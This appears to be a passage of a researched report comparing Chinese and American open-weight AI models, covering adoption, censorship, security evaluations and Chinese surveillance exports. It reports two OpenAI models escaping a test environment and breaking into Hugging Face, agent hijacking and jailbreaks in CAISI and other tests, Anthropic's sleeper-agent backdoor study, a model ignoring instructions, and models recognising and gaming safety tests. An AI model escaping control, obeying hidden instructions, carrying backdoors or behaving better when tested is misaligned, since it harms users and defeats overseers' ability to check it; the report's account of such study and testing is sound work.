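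Munga describes this as a switch from Qwen to Gemma, but Sunbird has kept using both. It has also released a preview of *Sunflower Qwen3.5 9B*, which handles text in 67 African languages. On Sunbird's translation test, where 1 is a perfect match with a human translation, this model scores 0.56 in Luganda and 0.49 in Acholi, compared with 0.47 and 0.35 for the Gemma version. The Qwen model is much larger, so the comparison doesn't show that Alibaba's technology is better. But a developer might have reason to want both, with the Gemma version for a farmer who speaks into a phone and the Qwen version for an office that translates documents.

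In one month, Hugging Face recorded 426 downloads of the Gemma preview and 395 of the Qwen preview. Previews attract few users, but even a finished model for Acholi speakers would not visibly change a global download ranking, however useful it was in northern Uganda.

### SEA-LION in Singapore

AI Singapore, a research programme funded by the Singaporean government, builds the SEA-LION models for 11 Southeast Asian languages. It has changed the models' starting point several times. It trained the first version from scratch, then built on Meta's Llama. Google's *Beyond English* describes version 3, which was built on the company's Gemma 2 and was AI Singapore's best model at the time.

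In August 2025 AI Singapore released a version 4 of its model built on Google's Gemma 3. In November it released another version 4, built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. Alibaba had trained Qwen 3 on 119 languages and dialects, so it could already handle some of the region's languages. AI Singapore trained the model on more Southeast Asian text and also published a compressed copy that could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

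Within about three months, AI Singapore published versions of the same generation on an American and a Chinese model, and its users could choose whichever worked better for them. The order of the releases suggests a less dramatic change than the one in press reports, which presented the November release as Singapore dropping Meta for Alibaba.

### Do developers choose a product or a country?

Munga argues that African developers who use Qwen are choosing what China offers, and that better American products could win them back. The examples of Sunbird and AI Singapore support this view, as does a Chinese company's use of an American model. Akera and colleagues note that Alibaba built SeaLLM, a Southeast Asian model, on Meta's Llama 2.

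South Korean developers build on Chinese models more often than American ones, even though South Korea is a military ally of the United States and has AI companies of its own. Of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 percent were built on Chinese models, up from 22 percent in 2025, and 35.9 percent were built on American ones. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports these figures from a South Korean think tank. Qwen's quality, price and availability are much more likely to explain such a rapid change than anything in South Korea's foreign policy.

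Control over a model can matter more than its price. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Stan, Hugging Face's engineers first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to process the logs because they contained attack code. The engineers then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own machines. They chose it because it was available and capable, and no outside company's safeguards could block the investigation.

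Nationality still affects some choices. Hugging Face reports that Western organisations increasingly want commercially usable alternatives to Chinese models, and that people tend to use models from their own region. A bank or a ministry may worry about political bias or security, even if its engineers prefer Qwen. Decisions by American companies and governments leave users in Russia and Cuba with fewer options than users in Kenya.

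Munga's claim is therefore right about most developers who are free to choose, but less accurate about governments and regulated companies. Politics affects which models are available even to developers who can choose freely. Chinese companies publish their weights partly because foreign distrust and a shortage of chips make it hard for them to host models abroad.

### American open-weight models

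Google has released open-weight Gemma models since 2024, and OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, but American companies offered few large ones for much of 2025 and 2026. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original open model from the United States had fewer than 130 billion parameters. The largest from China had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion, depending on the month. The main American exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion.

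Counting American releases can overstate how many models American companies develop themselves. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 models in those seven months, more than any other company. But most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that an American company had trained further, compressed or adapted to its hardware. Nvidia and AMD optimise many of their releases for their own chips, and good free models help them sell those chips.

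In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, and a day later Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Both models have about 30 billion parameters and are designed for AI agents that run on a user's own machine. By the end of November, Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million downloads and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million.

Meta published Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as the MIT licence, whereas Llama had come with Meta's own conditions. This matters to companies that want to build products without a legal review of each new model. According to 华尔街见闻, 81 percent of the Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters released in 2026 used the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 percent of American models of that size.

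Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, which it offers as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

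Whether Ergo saves money depends on the cost of fixing a failure. Suppose a task costs $10 with Claude and $1 with Ergo, and each failure takes $50 of an engineer's time to fix. For 100 tasks, Claude would cost $1,750, including $750 for repairs, and Ergo would cost $1,850, including $1,750 for repairs. If each repair cost only $10, the totals would be $1,150 for Claude and $450 for Ergo. A developer in Nairobi, where engineers earn less than in San Francisco, may therefore have good reason to choose a cheap open-weight model that an American company would reject. The developer could make the same calculation for Kimi.

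## Are Chinese models less truthful or less secure than American ones?

Chinese models are less truthful than American ones on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and several research groups have measured the difference. The gap is much smaller on less sensitive questions. Security seems to depend more on the company than on the country. DeepSeek's 2025 models were far easier to attack than their American competitors, but a 2026 model from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, resisted attacks much better.

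### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Article 4 requires AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies registered 238 services in 2024. The agency also audits models after launch, and several companies tightened their filters during a campaign it ran from April to July 2025.

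A technical standard from February 2024 requires developers to test their models on two sets of questions. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set, which contains at least 500 questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of the second set, another 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system. A model that refused all political questions would fail the second test, so developers have a reason to train models to give approved answers as well as to refuse.

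The Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so they don't bind a Kenyan clinic that runs Qwen on its own servers. But a developer that also wants Chinese customers has to build a model that complies with them, and making a second version for foreigners would cost extra. Foreign users therefore often get a model that its developer trained to satisfy Chinese censors.

### Where the censorship happens

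| Stage | How it works | Is it in the downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Censors have deleted facts from Chinese websites, and developers screen out more | Yes |
| Later training | The developer rewards refusals and official answers | Yes, but further training can change it |
| Filters on the hosted service | Separate software blocks a question or deletes an answer | No |

Filters are the easiest form of censorship to see. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes DeepSeek's chatbot deleting its own answers on sensitive subjects. Evidently the model wrote the answers and separate software removed them. A user who downloads the weights avoids that software, but not the effects of training. The Washington Times (2025) reported within days of R1's release that the security firm Promptfoo had found censorship in DeepSeek's open model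 too.

Gaps in the training data are harder to fix than refusals, because a model can't provide facts it was never trained on. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also train their models on large amounts of foreign text, which probably covers most of the events that Chinese websites omit.

### How much do the models censor?

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions were about events and people that Chinese censors had blocked or that Human Rights Watch had covered, along with some less sensitive topics.

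BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model, 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. False answers like this may do more harm than refusals, because a student who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

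Chinese models might refuse more often for reasons unrelated to the law, such as different training data or weaker technology. To test this, Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English and found that the language mattered much less than where the model came from. They also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on which the gap between Chinese and American models shrank. If the Chinese models had simply been worse, they should have struggled with those questions too. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the Measures took effect, censored the least, although its university origins could also explain that.

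Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study doesn't prove the law caused the censorship. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to today's Qwen or Kimi. The researchers also queried the models through APIs, so some refusals could have come from filters on a company's servers rather than the models themselves.

Better evidence about the weights comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, which normally downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on its own servers. In late 2025 CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about sensitive subjects and counted how many Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Malaysian who reads news in Chinese would therefore notice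 much more censorship than someone in Mexico.

Language mattered more in CAISI's test than in Pan and Xu's, perhaps because CAISI counted talking points, Pan and Xu counted refusals, and they tested different models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which tested questions about political figures, found no simple pattern either. Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some of these refusals may have been honest, since a model that said it did not know a politician could also be counted as refusing.

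A high refusal rate can also reflect general caution. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests for this by matching 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity, and comparing how often four Chinese and four American models refuse each kind. If Chinese developers were just more cautious, their models would refuse more of both. But eight models is a small sample. They can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so even the most lopsided result would occur by chance about once in 70 tries.

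*InfoOps Bench* (2026) distinguishes censorship from caution by testing models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as its mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Ten of the 19 models complied with requests about these claims nearly as often as with requests about harmless political subjects. The two Chinese laboratories' models complied less readily, partly because of political censorship. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of the requests critical of China and 70 percent of the harmless political ones, which suggests that it is cautious about politics in general.

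### Can further training remove the bias?

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer censored questions. Perplexity listed about 300 subjects that Beijing censors, collected about 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained the model on factual answers. It found that the new model answered these questions freely and that its reasoning was about as good as the original's. R1 must therefore have kept the ability to discuss these subjects, and the censorship came mostly from the later stages of DeepSeek's training.

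Compressing a "decensored" model can bring back some of its censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision, but some refusals in line with Communist Party positions returned when it was compressed. Many users compress models to run them on cheaper machines, so a school that downloads a decensored model should test the version it will actually use. The retraining also reflects the judgement of the company that chose the answers, which named its model after the year of American independence.

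Most developers who adapt a Chinese model aren't trying to change its politics. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warns that each derivative carries the original model's training without disclosing its origin. The concern is reasonable because teaching Qwen a Ugandan language does not by itself correct what it learned about Tiananmen. This matters more for a history tutor than for an assistant that explains passport applications, but Pan and Xu found that censorship can affect unexpected topics. DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

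### The US government's tests

CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. The table shows those from September 2025 to July 2026.

| Published | Chinese model | Main American models compared | Subjects tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Ability, cost, security, censorship |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Ability, censorship |
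| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | Ability, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Ability, security, safeguards |
| July 2026, with Britain | Kimi K3 | The American models best at cyberattacks | Cyberattack ability, safeguards |

The first evaluation, by CAISI, was the harshest. It tested how well the models resisted two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. If a clinic's AI assistant opens that email, it may send the attacker a password instead of booking an appointment. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey such instructions. In jailbreaking, the user tricks the model into dropping its safeguards. In response to a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly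 malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Hijacking matters most to a buyer because it directly harms the person using the model. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted it much better than DeepSeek had. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against the model. CAISI then used an automated system to create new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models. Its safeguards against misuse were weaker. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused when CAISI had it develop working attacks step by step, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

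These tests don't fully separate the effect of a model being Chinese from the effect of it being open-weight. CAISI tested the American closed models with the safeguards their developers run on their servers, such as software that screens requests for dangerous content. It tested GLM-5.2 without any, because a user who downloads the weights gets none. This comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between the two products, but it can't show whether Chinese engineers build less secure models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which CAISI included in 2025, is a better comparison for that question.

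The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, a newer Zhipu model, repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A model that ignores its owner's instructions would not be a safe choice for a ministry, even if it also resists an attacker's.

Political bias in a model can also affect its security. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time in ordinary conditions, but 27 percent of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap. Ordinary coding tests would miss the problem because they rarely mention Tibet.

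A developer in any country could also deliberately train a model to behave harmfully only under certain conditions. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a model trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testing can't rule out such hidden behaviour, though users can at least examine an open-weight model.

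### Can a government judge its country's rivals?

When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, an American developer who removes restrictions from open models, accused the government of turning ordinary weaknesses into a security scare, and pointed out that it had found no spyware or hidden access in the weights. His criticism applies more to Lutnick's statement than to CAISI's measurements, because a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email puts its user at risk whether or not anyone intended it to.

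A stronger objection is that CAISI's tests count how often models repeat the Chinese government's narratives but not the American government's. Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to look for Chinese influence, so it measured that bias. Some of its tests are also secret, which stops developers from training on the answers but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

Politics can also affect what gets published. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. If officials can delay an inconvenient result, the published evaluations may not be a fair sample of all the tests.

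Still, CAISI has published findings that don't suit Washington. In 2025 it found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less money, but by May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. CAISI's tests put V4 about eight months behind the best American models, while the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a gap of about two months. Both sides had an interest in the result, but CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it had less freedom to pick flattering ones after seeing the scores.

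The British government's tests provide a partial check. The UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks, and CAISI had found the same for hacking ability overall. The two bodies' later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). But Britain and Japan are American allies, and these tests measured what attackers could do with the models, not whether the models tell the truth.

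StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes two tests of truthfulness from outside China and the United States. An Estonian report found that DeepSeek answered a question about Russian atrocities in Bucha vaguely and added, without being asked, that China had always supported peace. The Policy Genome project put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were mostly accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims. Seven questions are too few for a reliable error rate. The difference between languages may come more from propaganda in Russian training text than from Chinese law, in which case American models could have the same problem.

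Every test described here would also give a misleadingly good score to a model, from any country, that behaves better when tested than in a real office. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones at recognising when they are being tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional.

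None of CAISI's evaluations from May to July 2026 measured censorship either. NIST, its parent agency, says the centre has since renamed itself CAISSI. It has also assessed GLM-5.3, which NIST called the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The US government has thus become more interested in the capabilities of Chinese models than in the content of their answers.

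### The app and the weights

Most national restrictions on DeepSeek concern its app and website, which send users' data to China. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company said European law did not apply to it. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app from February to April 2025, and its regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred personal data abroad without users' consent. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek's services from government systems but let private citizens use them.

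The US House Select Committee on the CCP also alleges that the app sends American users' data to China. Running the weights on a disconnected server avoids that risk. When the Czech cybersecurity agency issued a warning about DeepSeek in July 2025, it exempted open models that run locally without contact with the company's servers. Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app but offered R1 to customers on its own cloud, after testing and modifying the model.

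Italy's regulator also blocked an American app, ChatGPT, for about four weeks in 2023 over its handling of personal data, and restored access after OpenAI made changes. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's hosted services have both leaked data. In March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and in January 2025 security researchers found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database that included chat records. But DeepSeek would find it harder than OpenAI to contest an intelligence agency's demand for data.

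### The same questions for American models

American models have political and cultural leanings as well. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Views differed between models from Chinese, Russian, Arab and Western developers, but the American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values. Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five OpenAI models with surveys from 107 countries. The models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which users in Egypt or Indonesia may find as foreign as China's.

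Some biases that seem specific to Chinese models also appear in American ones. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave DeepSeek more than 400 international crisis scenarios and found that it resembled models already known to favour escalation. Earlier work by the same group had found that tendency in American models from Meta and Google.

The US government has also tried to influence what models say. In July 2025, alongside his AI Action Plan, Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into them. The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. A company that wants federal contracts therefore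 has a financial reason to adjust its model to the administration's idea of neutrality, and foreign customers may get the same model.

This pressure is much weaker than China's. An American company can refuse the contract and still sell its model to everyone else, and it can criticise the order in public or challenge it in court. No official has to approve the model's political answers before release. American models answer questions about the Trump administration's failings, whereas DeepSeek's chatbot won't discuss the Tiananmen massacre. In the United States, owners may influence models more than officials do. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions, which users of the hosted service can't control.

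Language probably affects more people's answers than political censorship does. MMMLU is a general-knowledge exam translated into 14 languages, including Bengali, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5 scored 88 percent, Kimi K2 Thinking 83 percent, DeepSeek V3.1 82 percent and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 78 percent. On this exam, either Chinese model would have given a developer who needed open weights more correct answers than gpt-oss.

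An average over 14 languages hides the lowest scores. *IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2025) tested models in 17 African languages and found that they did much worse than in English or French. Google's Gemma 2, the best open model tested, performed only 63 percent as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models have improved since then, but a farmer who asks about a pesticide in Yoruba may still get a wrong answer to a question that the model would answer correctly in English.

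Safeguards can fail in these languages too. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu, and by trying several languages got GPT-4 to comply with 79 percent of them, compared with less than 1 percent in English. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, but the results show why a health ministry should test any model, Chinese or American, in the languages its patients speak.

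## Do AI exports spread surveillance and strengthen authoritarian rule?

AI exports have spread surveillance to many countries, and China sells more camera-based surveillance technology than any other country. It is less clear that these sales strengthen authoritarian governments. Some of these governments have used imported systems against their opponents, but researchers can't yet separate the effect of the equipment from a trend toward repression that had already begun. Israeli, European and American companies also sell surveillance technology, and American companies helped build China's own system.

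### How a safe city works

"Safe city" is Huawei's marketing name for a system that lets the police watch a whole city from one place. It is often part of a "smart city" project, which may also manage traffic and other services.

Street cameras send video to a data centre, where software reads number plates and turns each face into a list of numbers. It compares this list with others made from police or identity-card photographs, and alerts an officer if two are similar enough. A central platform combines these matches with criminal records and other government databases (Greitens, 2020, *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*). The police see the results in a command centre, where they can follow a person across the city in real time.

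Even accurate facial recognition software makes many mistakes when it scans enough faces. If cameras scan a million faces a day and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, officers receive 100 false alerts a day.

Police can use the same equipment to find a stolen car or to list the people who attended a rally. Its use depends on whose photographs they load into it and who may search the records.

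### How far have the systems spread?

Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, made the first widely used count of countries with AI surveillance. He searched public sources on 176 countries and found it in at least 75. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. About half of the advanced democracies used AI surveillance, a larger share than among autocracies.

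The index recorded only whether a country used the technology, so one airport system could count as much as cameras on every street. It also didn't distinguish lawful policing from spying on opponents. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the index obscured how much more surveillance China has than Western democracies and misidentified the main suppliers in some countries. Feldstein corrected parts of the index, and reported in *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022) that the technology was spreading further as it became cheaper.

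Greitens used a stricter definition, counting only Chinese platforms for policing and public security, and found them in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Huawei said its own systems were in more than 100 countries but declined to list them. Countries with high crime rates were more likely to buy the platforms, and so were countries of strategic importance to China. A country's level of democracy made little difference. France and Germany had such projects, as did Laos and Saudi Arabia.

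### Who sells to whom

The most detailed statistical study is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), by four economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They started with Feldstein's 1,300 sources, then searched company websites, news reports and a financial database for more deals. Software extracted the details and research assistants checked them. The economists found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

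| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 250 | 215 |
| Countries supplied, in the main sample of large economies | 83 | 57 |
| Average deals per mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average deals per autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

China's lead over the United States is modest. Germany came second in smart-city deals, with 124 to China's 158. Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI per country as other states, mainly because they are richer.

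To allow for wealth, Beraja and colleagues compared each country's sales of surveillance AI with its sales of other advanced technologies, such as robots, and adjusted for the size of the buyer's economy and its distance from the seller. By this measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while the American figure was close to zero. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent range is about 2 to 42 points for China and about −17 to 14 for the United States, so China's bias is probably real but could be small.

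Greitens's finding about democracy doesn't necessarily contradict this. She looked at whether a country had adopted a Chinese platform at all, while the economists asked whether China's sales of surveillance AI were more skewed towards less democratic buyers than its other exports were.

The data include only announced or reported deals, so secret sales are missing. American companies might be more embarrassed than Chinese ones to announce a sale to a dictator, but the results for China were similar when the economists excluded American exports. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had also restricted such sales themselves, starting with Microsoft in 2018. China's bias existed before then, though it was smaller.

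### Do governments buy cameras to suppress unrest?

Beraja and colleagues then compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in other years. A large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) made a country about 7 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in the same year, or nearly 10 points after adjusting for the country's own trend over time. This effect is substantial because these countries averaged only 2.2 Chinese deals each over 14 years. The chance of a deal in an average year was therefore at most about 16 percent.

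Imports did not rise in the years before unrest, which supports the idea that unrest leads to purchases. American deals did not follow unrest, as they should have if years with more news coverage simply produced more reports of both protests and contracts. Chinese sales of other advanced technologies didn't follow unrest either, though Chinese arms sales did. However, the measure of unrest is broad and includes events such as investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

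The equipment's effects are much harder to show. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline more, which the economists measured partly by whether the opposition could run without harassment. The decline was about as large for buyers of American equipment, though that estimate is less certain. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no clear decline.

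A president who plans to rig an election may buy cameras, harass candidates and close newspapers in the same year, and the election would get worse even if the cameras never worked. Beraja and colleagues accept this, and say the imports and the decline may both result from a move towards greater control. To isolate the cameras' effect, researchers would need to find countries that received them for reasons unrelated to their governments' plans.

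The study also tracked which of these countries became established democracies. Only 1 of the 21 that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest became one, compared with 5 of the other 23. If the purchases made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

### Uganda and Zambia

On 14 August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped two African governments spy on their opponents. In Uganda, security officials wanted to read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. According to the newspaper, they failed on their own and asked Huawei technicians, who got into his WhatsApp group within two days. The police then stopped the rallies he was planning and arrested him and dozens of his supporters. In Zambia, Huawei employees reportedly helped officials get into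 the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who ran an opposition news site, and locate the bloggers for arrest.

The newspaper's sources included security officials in both countries. Huawei denied all the allegations, saying an internal investigation had shown that its employees did none of these things. The Ugandan and Zambian governments also denied the story. The Journal found no evidence that Beijing had ordered the spying, that Huawei's executives in China knew of it, or that Huawei's products were especially suited to it. If the Journal's report is right, technicians who were there because of Huawei's contracts provided the help, and another company's staff could have done the same.

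Uganda was also installing street cameras in a $126 million Huawei project, though the hacking did not depend on them. After Wine's arrest in November 2020 set off protests in which dozens of people died, the Ugandan police said they had used the camera network to trace suspects. This is stronger evidence of how the government used the system than the Journal's report, because the police volunteered it. The police called the people they traced rioters, while Wine's party said many were simply its supporters.

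### What eleven African countries bought

The broadest recent study of surveillance systems in Africa, published by Britain's Institute of Development Studies in March 2026, found that 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion on systems that recognise faces or number plates in public places, mostly bought from Chinese companies with Chinese loans. Nigeria spent the most ($470 million), followed by Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million), according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). The true total is higher, because there were no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete ones for the other nine.

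Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, spent roughly $360 per resident, compared with about $2 in Nigeria. It has held competitive elections for decades, so heavy spending is not limited to dictatorships. Nigeria has about 10,000 cameras, according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend*, or $47,000 in spending per camera. That presumably includes networks, software and control rooms.

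The evidence of abuse varies by country. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the study and runs a digital rights organisation in Uganda, says in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* that Uganda and Zimbabwe use face recognition to identify protesters and government critics. Inter Press Service reports only that critics in Zimbabwe fear such targeting. In Mozambique, researchers found cameras in areas where the opposition is strong, but those areas may also have more crime, so the cameras' location doesn't show what they are for.

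Fear of the cameras can keep people away from a protest even if the face recognition doesn't work. Wakabi says that activists and journalists have become less willing to attend protests because they expect to be identified later. This harm is real but hard to measure, since nobody can count the people who stayed home because of a camera.

### Do the cameras reduce crime?

The African study found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced serious crime or terrorism in any of the 11 countries. Six years earlier, Greitens had similarly described rigorous evidence on Chinese platforms outside China as "thin to nonexistent". The systems may have had an effect that nobody has measured properly, but governments that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them should be able to demonstrate it.

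The companies' own figures are unreliable. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in the parts of Kenya its system covered. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of CSIS pointed out in 2019 that Kenya's police had recorded a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. Governments also tend to install cameras after a year of high crime, so crime might well have fallen without them.

Research on ordinary security cameras is better. In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of studies and found that crime fell by about 13 percent in places with cameras, compared with similar places without them. The effect was strongest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Most of the studies were British or American, so the results may not apply to Lagos or Nairobi, where the police may take longer to respond. Still, the results suggest that cameras alone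 would do little to prevent murder or terrorism.

### Supply, demand or weak law

Observers disagree about why these systems spread and why governments abuse them. Each explanation makes predictions that the evidence can partly test.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China promotes the systems | Sales follow Chinese loans and strategic interests | Countries that matter to Beijing buy more | Countries that receive more Chinese aid don't buy more |
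| Governments want them | Sales follow crime or unrest, and buyers find another supplier if China refuses | Purchases rise with both crime and unrest | Some countries with little serious crime or terrorism buy them too |
| The law is weak | The same equipment does more harm where courts and parliaments can't restrain the police | Elections in mature democracies did not clearly worsen after they bought Chinese systems | Democracies differ in many other ways |

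CSIS's *China’s Smart Cities in Africa* notes that China promotes its systems partly through the same kind of tied loans that paid for its networks and data centres. China also trains foreign police, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted nearly 900 courses for at least 138 countries since 2000. The courses may teach Chinese methods of control as well as create customers. The United States, the Soviet Union and East Germany also trained friendly security forces during the Cold War.

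Chinese companies also have a commercial advantage. Their government is a huge customer, and police contracts give them access to large amounts of video for training their software. In earlier work, Beraja and colleagues found that companies became more likely to export after winning such contracts. This advantage would make Chinese systems attractive abroad even if Beijing had no foreign policy aims.

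A surveillance deal in the Philippines combined local demand with Chinese supply and financing. During President Xi's visit in November 2018, the government agreed to buy a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese construction company for about $400 million. A Chinese state bank was to lend 94 percent of the money. Philippine officials wanted to cut crime by 15 percent and speed up emergency responses by 25 percent. Without the loan, the government might have bought a smaller system or none.

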